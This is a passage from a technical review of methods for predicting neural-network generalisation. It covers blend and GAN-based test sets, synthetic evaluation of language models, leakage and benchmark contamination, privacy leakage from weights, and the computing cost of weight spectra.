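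The other quantity is the network's error rate on blended images. Natekar and Sharma average two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and check whether the network still predicts that class. This adapts mixup, a technique for making training examples that normally blends images from different classes. They keep to one class because a network that never trained on cross-class blends may handle them badly however well it generalises. Their version can also expose wrong labels. If a truck in the training set is labelled as a cat, blending it with a real cat will probably confuse the network.

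If the two networks in the example misclassify 5% and 10% of their blends, they score 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the second should have the larger gap. Rescaling a layer's outputs changes neither factor, which makes the product easier to compare between architectures.

Natekar and Sharma report that 1% of the training examples, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, can be enough for a reasonable estimate. This cannot hold for every dataset. Oxford Flowers has 102 classes and only 2,040 training images in the contest, so a 1% sample would miss most of the classes.

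### Perturbation response curves

A half-and-half blend tests only one strength of alteration. Schiff and colleagues vary the strength and plot the network's accuracy at each level, which gives a perturbation response curve. Their main summary, the Gi-score, borrows from the Gini coefficient of income inequality. It compares the accumulated area under the curve with that of an ideal network whose accuracy never falls. If A(s) is the accuracy at strength s, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score works out as

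Gi = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − s)(1 − A(s)) ds

The factor (1 − s) gives more weight to errors caused by small alterations. Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 60% as the alterations get stronger, while another's drops to 60% at the slightest alteration and stays there. Both have the same accuracy at full strength, but the first has a Gi-score of 0.13 and the second 0.40.

The table compares four measures by the contest's conditional mutual information score, multiplied by 100. "Blend margins", another of Natekar and Sharma's measures, are first-order margins computed on blended images. The Gi-scores use same-class blends of the input images.

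| Task | Winning entry | Blend margins | Gi-score | Constrained margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 39.37 |
| 2 | 32.05 | 47.33 | 41.75 | 51.12 |
| 4 | 31.79 | 43.22 | 22.97 | 21.48 |
| 5 | 15.92 | 34.57 | 11.46 | 5.12 |
| 6 | 43.99 | 11.46 | 42.44 | 30.52 |
| 7 | 12.59 | 21.98 | 16.21 | 12.60 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 1.48 | 5.10 | 13.54 |
| 9 | 25.86 | 20.78 | 30.54 | 51.46 |
| Average | 21.43 | 22.74 | 21.41 | 28.15 |

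The winning entry came first because Tasks 6 to 9 decided the contest. It averages 22.9 on those tasks, compared with 13.9 for blend margins. On the four earlier tasks, blend margins average 31.6 and the winning entry averages 19.9. Constrained margins have the best overall average but come last on Tasks 4 and 5.

On average, measuring the whole curve did no better than the winning entry. Combining the Gi-score with accuracy on half-and-half blends raised the average to 23.62, but this combination can only score networks as part of a set. The Gi-score has a clearer advantage when the alteration is known in advance. Schiff and colleagues trained networks and tested them on rotated, shifted or recoloured images. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the Gi-score predicted the gap better than both average accuracy along the curve and accuracy on randomly altered training images. The researchers acknowledge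 that they have no theory of why the score works.

### A test set from a generator

In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) make new images with a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of blending two photographs, which rarely produces a realistic image. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones.

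1. Train a GAN on the classifier's own training set, giving the generator a class label along with the random numbers.
2. Generate at least as many images as the training set contains, in the same class proportions. The label given to the generator serves as the correct answer.
3. Run the classifier on these images and count the correct answers.
4. Use the result as the predicted held-out accuracy, or subtract it from training accuracy to predict the gap.

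The predictions were close in absolute terms as well as in rank. Using synthetic accuracy directly as the estimate gave an R² of 0.80 and a τ of 0.85 for CIFAR-10 classifiers from several architecture families. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in more categories, R² was 0.92 and τ was 0.80.

For the contest, Zhang and colleagues used one GAN design with default settings. They left out Tasks 6 and 7 because the GAN did not suit their small, uneven training sets. The second-placed method in the table scored networks by how well they performed on altered training images, such as flipped or recoloured ones.

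| Task | Synthetic test set | Winning entry | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.62 | 0.00 | 52.59 |
| 2 | 34.72 | 32.05 | 20.62 |
| 4 | 52.80 | 31.79 | 57.81 |
| 5 | 53.56 | 15.92 | 24.89 |
| 8 | 30.25 | 9.24 | 13.79 |
| 9 | 33.51 | 25.86 | 11.30 |

(Zhang and colleagues give the winning entry 25.22 and 22.19 on Tasks 1 and 2. In Natekar and Sharma's paper, those scores belong to a tuned Davies–Bouldin index alone, so the table uses their figures for the full entry.)

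The synthetic test set beats the winning entry on all six tasks and the runner-up on five. It averages 44.6, compared with 30.3 for constrained margins on the same tasks, although constrained margins do better on Tasks 2 and 9. The advantage may be smaller on other kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues note that the GAN's default settings may suit CIFAR-10 and similar datasets especially well, because engineers developed them on such data.

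### Why the samples are informative

The result is puzzling because the generator learned only from the training set, so its samples cannot contain any information about the source of the images that the training set lacks. If it copied training images, every well-fitted classifier would score close to 100% and the predicted gap would be zero. GANs also tend to produce too little variety (mode collapse), and their images are of limited use for training classifiers.

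Part of the answer is probably that the images only have to be new to the classifier. Its weights have adapted to particular training images, so it has an advantage on those that it lacks on a plausible new image, even one that the generator derived from the same data. The generator's design also adds assumptions about what images look like that are not in the training images themselves. Testing also needs less variety than training. Ten thousand images that resemble random draws are enough to estimate accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point, but may be far too few to train a good classifier.

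Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They compared the training, test and synthetic images in the feature space of each classifier, using the mean and covariance of each class. For classifiers with at least 97% training accuracy, the synthetic images were closer to the test images than to the training images. The same was true for architectures unlike the GAN's discriminator. This is partly expected, since each classifier had fitted only the training images. The researchers know of no theory that fully explains the result.

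The way the generator is trained can also make a synthetic test set favour one method of training classifiers over another. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues cropped and flipped the real images shown to the discriminator, but not the generated ones. Synthetic accuracy then differed substantially from test accuracy for classifiers trained without such alterations, while classifiers trained with them were hardly affected.

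### Explanation or substitute validation set

Mouton and colleagues left the GAN method out of their comparison. They call it useful in practice but object that it does not link a network's characteristics to its generalisation. On this view, the generated images simply serve as a validation set. A low score on them predicts a low score on real images but explains neither score. The objection also applies to part of the winning entry, because a blend of two training images is a crude synthetic test image.

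Natekar and Sharma see their measures as more than a substitute for testing, because they argue that consistent, robust and well-separated representations help a network to generalise. They also draw a parallel with theories of human vision. Zhang and colleagues are more modest about the GAN method. They hope that explaining why it works will show what GANs learn despite their faults, which could contribute to a theory of generalisation.

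Margins and cluster indices are better candidates than synthetic test sets for explaining generalisation, because they describe properties of the network. But evidence that these properties cause good generalisation is weak. Mouton and colleagues cite earlier work by Elsayed and others, who trained networks to have larger margins. The margins grew, but test accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who only wants to choose a network needs to know how a synthetic test set compares with real held-out data, and the contest scores do not show how many real test images would be as useful as a synthetic set.

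### Diffusion models and language models

Newer work often combines a generator with a few real labelled examples, which takes it beyond what a training-data predictor may use. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, divide the space of inputs into areas, each centred on one real example. With unlimited data, they prove that

true error ≥ synthetic error − Σ p_i d_i

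where p_i is the share of real data in area i, and d_i is the average difference in loss between real and synthetic examples there. A better generator makes d_i smaller and the bound tighter. Their method searches the generated examples for a set that makes a finite-sample version of this bound as high as possible. It estimated error more accurately than the alternatives they tried, on simulated and tabular data.

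Synthetic examples may help most where real ones are scarcest. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on chest X-rays to turn random noise into new images in small steps. The rarest combinations of age, sex and race had 47 to 92 training images each. The model encodes the three attributes separately, so it can generate combinations that were missing from its training data. Testing a fixed classifier on the generated X-rays gave more accurate estimates of how well it performs on rare groups.

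For language models, another language model can write the test questions. This generator has learned from far more than the tested model's training set, so the puzzle about GANs does not arise, but its questions may be too easy or too hard. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The questions were often valid, but language models found them easier than the human-written originals. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the correlation between accuracy on synthetic questions and accuracy on human-written ones was 0.74 in one comparison. The correlation fell to 0.28 when a smaller generator wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%.

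A synthetic test can rank models in the same order as the original test even if its questions are harder. *YourBench* (2025) recreated seven subjects of MMLU, a broad exam for language models, from Wikipedia articles. The new questions seemed harder, yet the models' average scores had exactly the same order as on the original. For individual subjects, the rank correlation was only 0.30. Agreement is weaker still for systems that search documents before answering. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models in such systems and found that synthetic and human tests often ranked them differently, with some values of τ below zero. According to *SHELF* (2026), neural search systems rank machine-written text well above equivalent human text, which could bias tests of search itself.

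## How information leaks into a prediction

A language model may have trained on its test questions, which is one reason to write new ones. This is a form of leakage, where a predictor or its evaluation uses information that would not be available in the predictor's claimed use. Near-copies of the test networks, traces of the training recipe and choices made after seeing test results can also make a predictor look better than it is. Information can also leak out of a network, because its weights can reveal what was in its training data.

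### Near-copies on both sides of a split

Two networks with the same hyperparameters but different random seeds usually have similar generalisation gaps. If one is used to fit a predictor and the other to test it, the predictor can do well on the second just by repeating the gap of the first.

Unterthiner and colleagues point out that this may have happened in the 2018 margin study by Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues. That study trained three networks with each combination of settings but did not keep all three on the same side of the split. The variance of the gap was about 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in their seed and 10⁻³ among all networks, which correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.3 and 3 percentage points.

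Suppose a predictor contains no information about generalisation but can recognise which settings produced a network. For each test network, it outputs the gap of a fitted network with the same settings. The average squared error is twice the variance between seeds, so

R² = 1 − (2 × 10⁻⁵) / 10⁻³ = 0.98

This predictor would have nothing to copy for a network with new settings. Even if only a random half of the networks goes into the fitting set, three in four test networks have at least one match there.

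The effect on the margin study was probably much smaller, because its predictor was a linear regression on 20 numbers and could not store a separate gap for each of 72 or more combinations of settings. Unterthiner and colleagues describe the problem only as a possible shortcut.

In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tried to identify the subject area of a model's fine-tuning data. A pilot reached 100% accuracy, but for each test model, the fitting set contained another model trained on the same dataset with a different seed. A control with shuffled labels showed that the classifier was recognising individual datasets. In the main experiment, Rane held out all models trained on the same dataset together, and accuracy was between 42% and 64%, depending on what the classifier could observe.

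The simplest remedy is to keep all networks with the same settings on one side of the split, or to train only one network per combination of settings, as Unterthiner and colleagues did. Even with randomly chosen settings, near-copies can still occur if there are many networks and few settings that vary. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters that differed mainly in learning rate, number of epochs and dropout rate, so almost every test adapter must have had a close neighbour in the fitting set.

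### Weights reveal the training recipe

A predictor does not need a near-copy if it can infer the hyperparameters from the weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small convolutional networks on five image datasets with random settings, then trained classifiers to recover those settings from the weights. Among networks with the same architecture, the classifiers recovered the dataset, optimiser, activation function and initialisation method with fairly high accuracy, but not the batch size. On several of these tasks, a linear classifier that used statistics of each layer did nearly as well as a deep network. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, contained a good deal of information about how the network was trained.

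They also fitted a linear regression to predict test accuracy from the settings. Initialisation had the largest effect on average, followed by the activation function and the optimiser. These three settings were also the easiest to identify from the weights. A learned predictor could therefore get much of its accuracy by identifying the settings and predicting the typical test accuracy of networks trained with them.

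A useful check is to fit a second predictor to the hyperparameters alone. In Unterthiner and colleagues' collection, this predictor reached an R² of 0.934. Most of the original predictor's success could therefore come from the hyperparameters, but the layer statistics removed about three quarters of the error that the hyperparameters left. Han and colleagues compared their predictor only with other predictors that use the weights. Their adapters all trained on the same full dataset, so three settings might explain much of the variation in accuracy. Without a hyperparameter-only baseline, it is hard to say how much of their Pearson correlation of 0.990 reflects anything beyond those settings.

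A predictor can legitimately use traces of the training recipe in the weights if its purpose is to sort undocumented networks from a familiar training procedure. But this is leakage if the predictor is presented as evidence that the weights can be used to predict how well a particular network learned. Testing that claim requires networks with unfamiliar recipes. One way is to hold out every network trained with one optimiser when fitting the predictor, then test on those networks. A stricter test is to rank networks that differ only in their seed, because the recipe cannot help distinguish them.

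### Choosing a measure after seeing the results

A formula with no fitted coefficients can still contain held-out information if its designer adjusted it after seeing test accuracy. For example, Wilson and colleagues set λ in their free energy at the epoch with the lowest test error. Held-out information can leak through a measure's sign in the same way, as it did for the Frobenius norm in Kuhn and colleagues' regression.

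Trying many variants also produces good scores by chance. On a collection of 20 networks, a useless measure has an average τ of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If a researcher tries 20 independent useless measures, the best one will have a τ of about 0.30 on average, or about 0.35 if the researcher can also reverse the sign of each measure. Real variants of a measure resemble one another, so the same number of attempts inflates the best score less, but still inflates it.

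The remedy is to choose the formula, its sign and its constants before testing it on new networks. The organisers of the 2020 contest ensured this by hiding the final tasks. Rane finalised the datasets, the splits and the scoring program before training any models, and ran the program once on the full collection. The result contradicted Rane's hypothesis that weights would be more informative than internal activations or generated text.

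### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data include items from the test. The test score then partly measures memory. If a model has seen a share c of the items and does as well on them as on its other training examples, its score is

score = (1 − c)H + cT

If the true held-out accuracy H is 60%, the training accuracy T is 95% and c is 30%, the score is 70.5%. The apparent generalisation gap shrinks from 35 points to 24.5.

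Developers can find it hard to keep test items out of training data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark quickly appear in code repositories, forums and other datasets. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) states that developers increasingly use benchmarks in post-training (the stages after pretraining), which makes contamination more likely and harder to detect.

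#### Two controlled experiments

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, to the pretraining data of small language models (34 to 344 million parameters). Scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies but reached the maximum with about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

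Loss was much more sensitive to contamination than accuracy was. When the training data included a single copy of the test set, most models had a lower test loss than the researchers estimated for unlimited training on clean data. They extrapolated that estimate from small models, but the result suggests that contamination can badly distort test loss before it visibly affects accuracy.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure on tasks that no model could have seen before. Each of the 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and an arbitrary key determined which was correct, so an unexposed model could only guess. Singh trained adapters in pairs, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one adapter in the pair had seen the answer and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a baseline of about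 25%. These figures depend on the design, in which each training record appeared 32 times.

Unlike the gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, these persisted when the tasks were reworded. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the database or programming interface. The gains probably persisted because Singh's models had to remember only a link between a key and an answer, which remained valid in the new wording, while Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce whole solutions. Rewording a test can therefore expose word-for-word memorisation but miss a memorised answer.

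#### What predictors can detect

Contamination can distort a benchmark score while hardly changing a predictor that averages over the training data, such as sharpness, because the leaked items are a tiny part of a large training set. The predicted gap may therefore still be right for new questions. But if someone checks the prediction against the contaminated score, a predictor that correctly indicates a large gap will look wrong. A predictor fitted to contaminated scores will also reproduce their errors.

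A weights-only predictor has no information about which questions are on the test. One model can score well on a contaminated test and badly on a clean one, but the predictor gives the same output for both because the model's weights are the same.

Severe overfitting can still leave traces in the weights. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. It first memorised the digits and did badly on new ones, then generalised well, and finally lost test accuracy while training accuracy stayed almost perfect. At each stage, the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and compared the shuffled matrix's spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. In the last phase, some eigenvalues lay far outside that distribution.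 In the first phase there were practically none, although the network was also doing badly on new digits, so the method can miss early memorisation completely. Some of the outlying eigenvalues are also harmless, and the researchers had to run random inputs through the network to tell which.

#### Why a private test set is not enough

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that keeping the test private, the usual remedy, closes only one of five routes to contamination.

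| Type | Information that reaches the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Keep the test out of the training data |
| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the item | Trace sources, or write items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | Many examples with the same pattern | Change names and numbers, or generate new items |
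| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Isolate the model and review its transcripts |

A coding agent can find the answer during the test if its repository still contains the later change that fixed the bug. No predictor based only on the weights and training data can detect this.

Angulo and colleagues also had outside coders examine 41 documents that describe models or evaluations. None of the documents addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed about the details, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the reporting is clearly incomplete.

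### What the weights disclose about the training data

Someone can use a weights-only predictor without handling the training data, but that does not make it safe to share the weights of a model trained on private records.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, explain that these attacks exploit differences in how a model behaves on training data and held-out data. The crudest attack guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly. This guess is right for a share T of the training records and wrong for a share H of the others. If half the records come from the training set,

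attack accuracy = ½T + ½(1 − H) = ½ + g/2

With no generalisation gap, the attack is no better than a coin flip. It would be right 57% of the time for the Inception network trained on true labels and 95% of the time for the one trained on random labels.

A small gap does not guarantee privacy, because a model may label training records and new records equally well but be more confident about the training records. Stronger attacks measure such differences by training many reference models, some with a given record and some without it. Preen and Smith cite work by Nasr and others in which the gap was a poor predictor of how well attacks worked when they also used a model's internal state.

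Training the reference models takes a lot of compute, so Preen and Smith tested whether weight spectra could identify vulnerable models with less. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on a table of numerical records, and attacked them using 64 reference models. Stable rank, the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio of a layer, correlated with overall attack success more strongly than the generalisation gap did. This is promising for screening, but the networks also differed in depth and width. Both can change stable rank directly, so a comparison among networks of the same shape would be more convincing.

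#### Subject area and composition

Weights may also reveal what the training data were about. Rane fine-tuned a language model with 0.8 billion parameters on 18 datasets from five subject areas, including medicine, code and mathematics, with two seeds per dataset. For each model, a classifier fitted to models trained on the other datasets predicted the subject area from statistics of the weight changes. The predictions were right for 15 of 36 models, an accuracy of 0.417 compared with 0.20 for guessing.

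The 95% confidence interval is 0.250 to 0.583 if all 36 predictions are independent. But the two models for each dataset trained on the same examples, so their predictions are likely to be right or wrong together. Resampling whole datasets gives an interval of 0.194 to 0.639, which includes chance, so Rane does not treat the result as established. The evidence from internal activations (0.611) and from generated text and token probabilities (0.639) is stronger because both intervals exclude chance even when whole datasets are resampled.

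The classifier always identified the exact dataset from the weights if it had already seen another model trained on that dataset, even when the models were trained on different samples from it. Weight statistics are therefore good for recognising a known dataset but may provide little information about an unknown one. They are also sensitive to the training settings. When Rane raised the rank of the adapters from 16 to 64, the classifier labelled all five of the new adapters as medical.

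Rane's statistics leave out the directions of the weight changes, which may contain more information. Han and colleagues trained over 10,000 adapters (small files of weights) for an image generator, each on photographs of one person. They then used the directions to predict 40 attributes of that person's appearance. Given one adapter for a person with an attribute and one for a person without it, their method scored the first higher about 90% of the time.

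An attacker who has some related data can learn more. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the proportions of categories in a model's fine-tuning data from the weights before and after fine-tuning and 2,500 labelled examples from the same source. The average error was 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal proportions. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public web text for documents that could have produced the same change in weights. On a news classification task, a model trained on the documents they found reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. The search worked even when none of the true training data was available.

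One remedy is to attack a model before releasing it, to check for leaks. Secure research facilities require owners to show that a model trained on sensitive data does not disclose information about individuals. Another remedy is differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much any single record affects the weights. This makes membership inference harder, but it does not hide the data's subject area, which depends on the dataset as a whole.

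### A checklist for a clean evaluation

1. State which networks the predictor is for, and what information its user will have.
2. Fix the formula, its sign, its constants and the scoring program before looking at held-out accuracies.
3. Keep networks that share settings or training runs on the same side of the split.
4. If the predictor should work on new recipes, datasets or pretrained networks, leave out whole groups of them for testing.
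5. On the same split, score a predictor that uses only the hyperparameters and another that uses only training accuracy.
6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling groups of related networks instead of single networks.
7. Use the final test set once, and report how many variants came before.
8. For a language model, report with each score how much time and how many attempts the model had, and which types of contamination the test controlled for. Write "unknown" where that is the honest answer, as Angulo and colleagues recommend.
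9. Before publishing weights trained on private data, test them with a strong membership inference attack, even if the generalisation gap is small.

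## Computing cost and access to data

Testing a network on held-out examples often takes little computation. The alternatives range from a norm of the weights, which takes a few operations per weight, to a learned predictor, which requires training hundreds of networks first. Access can matter even more than computation, because many developers publish a model's weights without its training data, and others publish neither.

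### Counting operations

Running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment), one multiplication and one addition. Computing gradients with respect to the inputs as well brings the total to about four, and a full training step takes about six. The table uses these figures. A "pass" means running the network once over the training examples the user has chosen. The search lengths are assumptions, except for the pruning search, which follows Kuhn and colleagues.

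| Calculation | Assumption | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and layer statistics | A few operations per weight | One or a few tokens |
| Training loss | None | 1 pass |
| Margins | One competing class per example | 2 passes |
| Constrained margins | Ten steps towards the boundary | 20 passes |
| Pruning search | 50 candidate shares | 2 to 51 passes |
| Noise search | Ten noise levels, ten draws at each | 100 passes |
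| Worst-case sharpness | Ten sizes, 20 gradient steps at each | 600 passes |
| Synthetic test set | Two networks of the classifier's size, 100 epochs | 600 passes over the full training set |

The pruning search starts with 98% of the weights removed, so it is quickest for networks that tolerate pruning well. If it tries pruning levels two percentage points apart, a network that must keep 10% of its weights needs five trials, and one that must keep 40% needs 20. Bisection would need only about six trials for any network, provided the loss rises steadily as more weights are removed.

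Each pass takes less computation on a smaller sample, and 1% of the training set was sometimes enough for the winning contest entry. The image generator must still be trained on the full set, but its synthetic images can then be used to test every classifier trained on the same data, with one pass over the images per classifier.

Building a model collection takes far more computation than any of these calculations. Kuhn and colleagues trained 324 networks for 380 epochs each. Those 123,120 epochs are equivalent to about 370,000 passes. Measuring the prunability of all 324 networks took at most 16,500 passes, less than 5% of that. Someone with a learned predictor can use it for many later predictions without building another collection, but only for networks similar to those in the original one.

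### Spectra of a 7-billion-parameter model

Spectra do not fit the table because the computation they need depends on the shapes of the matrices. LLaMA-7B, for example, is a language model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an inner width of 11,008. Each layer has four square attention matrices and three rectangular feed-forward matrices, which together hold about 6.5 billion weights across all layers. The embeddings, which link the vocabulary to the layers, bring the total close to 7 billion.

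The standard method first reduces a matrix to bidiagonal form, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and directly beside it, and then finds the singular values of this simpler matrix. Almost all the work is in the first step. For an m × n matrix with m ≥ n, Faverge, Langou and colleagues (2016), in *Bidiagonalization with Parallel Tiled Algorithms*, give its cost as

4mn² − (4/3)n³

which is (8/3)n³ for a square matrix. If m is more than 5/3 of n, it is cheaper to compress the matrix to a square one first, by a QR factorisation. *Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2022) gives the cost of that route as 2mn² + 2n³. The inner width here is 2.7 times the outer width, so the compression is worthwhile.

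| Matrix | Number in the model | Operations for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 128 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| 11,008 × 4,096 | 96 | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 4.9 × 10¹³ |

Computing all the layer spectra takes 7.2 × 10¹³ operations, or 8.6 × 10¹³ without the compression. Running the model takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so computing the spectra with compression takes as many operations as processing roughly 5,500 tokens, or about ten pages of text.

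These figures are for computing only the singular values, which are enough to calculate a tail exponent. According to *Minimizing Communication for Eigenproblems and the Singular Value Decomposition* (2010), computing the singular vectors too raises the number of operations for a square matrix from (8/3)n³ to (20/3)n³.

Some measures need less computation. The free energy of Wilson and colleagues uses only the last layer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, computing the spectrum of that layer takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, a sixtieth of the number needed for all the other layers. The spectral norm needs only the largest singular value of each matrix. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) reports that a full decomposition of a matrix 10,000 wide took 47.3 seconds on an A100 GPU, while finding 50 extreme values took 0.77 seconds.

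Another shortcut is to form WᵀW and compute its eigenvalues. This takes about 4.7 × 10¹³ operations if the program exploits the matrix's symmetry, but rounding errors can make the smallest eigenvalues inaccurate. These errors hardly affect a tail exponent, but they could distort the log determinant in the free energy.

### Operations and seconds

Computing spectra takes longer than the operation count suggests. Faverge and colleagues explain that about half the work of the standard reduction is multiplying a matrix by one vector at a time. In that half, each number fetched from memory is used in only two operations, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. *Efficient GPU-Centered Singular Value Decomposition Using the Divide-and-Conquer Method* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a V100 GPU's peak speed as 15.7 trillion single-precision operations per second and its memory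 speed as 900 gigabytes per second. At four bytes per number, the memory can supply enough data for only 0.45 trillion operations per second, about 3% of the peak.

Measured times are longer than operation counts suggest. *AlphaPruning* (2024) uses weight spectra to decide how heavily to prune each layer of LLaMA-7B. This step is mostly singular value decompositions, and it took 462 seconds on one A40 GPU and 57 seconds on eight. For 7.2 × 10¹³ operations, the single GPU averaged 0.16 trillion per second, which is 1% of the peak speed of the V100, an older card.

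Running a language model uses a GPU much more efficiently than computing the spectra does, because the model can process many tokens together. At half the V100's peak speed, it would process about 600 tokens per second, or 275,000 tokens in the 462 seconds the spectra take. That is about 50 times the estimate based on the operation count.

Computing the spectra still takes far less compute than a pass over a large training set. One pass over a trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 180 million times as many as the spectra, and would take the same GPU more than 50 years. A pruning or noise search would not use the whole set, but 100 passes over a sample of a million tokens would still take about two days.

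A small held-out test is a much stronger alternative to the spectra. A thousand multiple-choice questions of 100 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens. Running the model on them takes 18 times as many operations as computing the spectra, but would finish in under three minutes at the same speed. The test gives an accuracy with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, while the spectra give only an unreliable ranking. Saving computation is therefore a poor reason to prefer spectra when suitable questions are available.

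### Who has the data and the weights

A developer usually has the weights, the training data and a held-out set, and can choose between predictors based only on their accuracy and the compute they need. Wilson and colleagues point out that developers often train large models on undisclosed or proprietary data, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare models from different laboratories by any measure that needs those data.

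If a model's weights are public but its training data is not, an outsider can compute norms, spectra and learned predictions from the weights, but can't compute prunability, sharpness or margins on the training set. Public text is not a substitute for the training set, because the model may have trained on only part of that text, and the measured loss would then mix training loss and held-out loss in unknown proportions.

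Some companies offer a model only through an online interface and keep the weights private. Outsiders then cannot use weights-only or training-data predictors, because both require the weights. They can still run held-out tests by sending the model questions and scoring its answers. This method needs the least access to the model but the most labelled data.

Weights-only predictors therefore have a fairly narrow role for language models. They are most useful to someone who has the weights but lacks trustworthy test questions, perhaps because the available questions may have leaked into the training data or because labelling new ones requires scarce experts.

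### Training for a single pass

Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures for many epochs, which gives them time to memorise. Developers often train large language models for only about one pass over the data, which changes what a generalisation measure has to predict.

After a model has trained on t batches of text, the training program computes the loss on batch t + 1 and then uses it to update the weights. Batch t + 1 has not yet influenced the model when this loss is computed, so the loss estimates the held-out loss on text from the same source. Averaging over recent batches makes the estimate more precise. The calculation is already part of training, so the estimate requires no extra computation, and there is almost no gap between training and held-out loss left to predict.

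The estimate becomes too optimistic if the data contain many duplicates or if the developer trains on the same data more than once. It also applies only to text like the current training mixture. Loss measured on old batches after training is a different quantity, because the model has already learned from them.

Users care more about whether the model can solve mathematics problems or write working programs than about its loss, and the loss is a weaker guide to these abilities. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), accuracy on individual tasks varied much more from one checkpoint to the next than validation loss did, especially for small models. Averages over several tasks, or the probability the model assigned to the correct text, were steadier.

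*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that more training data, larger models and more computation all lowered the training loss of chemical language models, but their effect on later tasks varied widely. Other measures taken during training did not reliably track the differences between tasks either. The paper suggests testing checkpoints on a small validation set from the target task, so the user still needs labelled held-out data.

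### Predicting answers without generating them

Testing a language model takes a lot of computation when it has to write out long answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) avoid this by predicting from the model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly.

1. At one checkpoint, have the model answer each of a set of training questions several times, and record the share of correct answers.
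2. Train a small Transformer, called a probe, to predict this share from the model's internal representations of the question.
3. At later checkpoints, run the model over the test questions without generating answers, and average the probe's predictions.

For the base version of OLMo3-7B, an open language model, this reduced the time per checkpoint from 0.78 hours to 0.05, a 15.6-fold reduction. The reduction was 61.4-fold for the version trained to follow instructions and 231.8-fold for the version that reasons at length before answering. Preparing the probe for the base model took 5.9 hours of collecting answers and 2.5 hours of training, so the method saves time overall only from about the twelfth checkpoint.

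The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher prediction to a question the model usually gets right than to one the model usually gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. The probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.58 for a regression on the model's loss on each question. A probe trained at 200,000 steps, early in the run, still scored 0.75 on the final checkpoint.

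The probe is worse at measuring how good a checkpoint is than at sorting questions by difficulty. Liu, Lun and colleagues damaged one checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights.

| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Weak noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Strong noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

Strong noise lowered the model's performance by more than 20 points, but the predicted performance fell by only six. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.76 for the probe trained on the undamaged checkpoint. A developer can use the probe to detect a drop in performance, but the probe badly underestimates its size.

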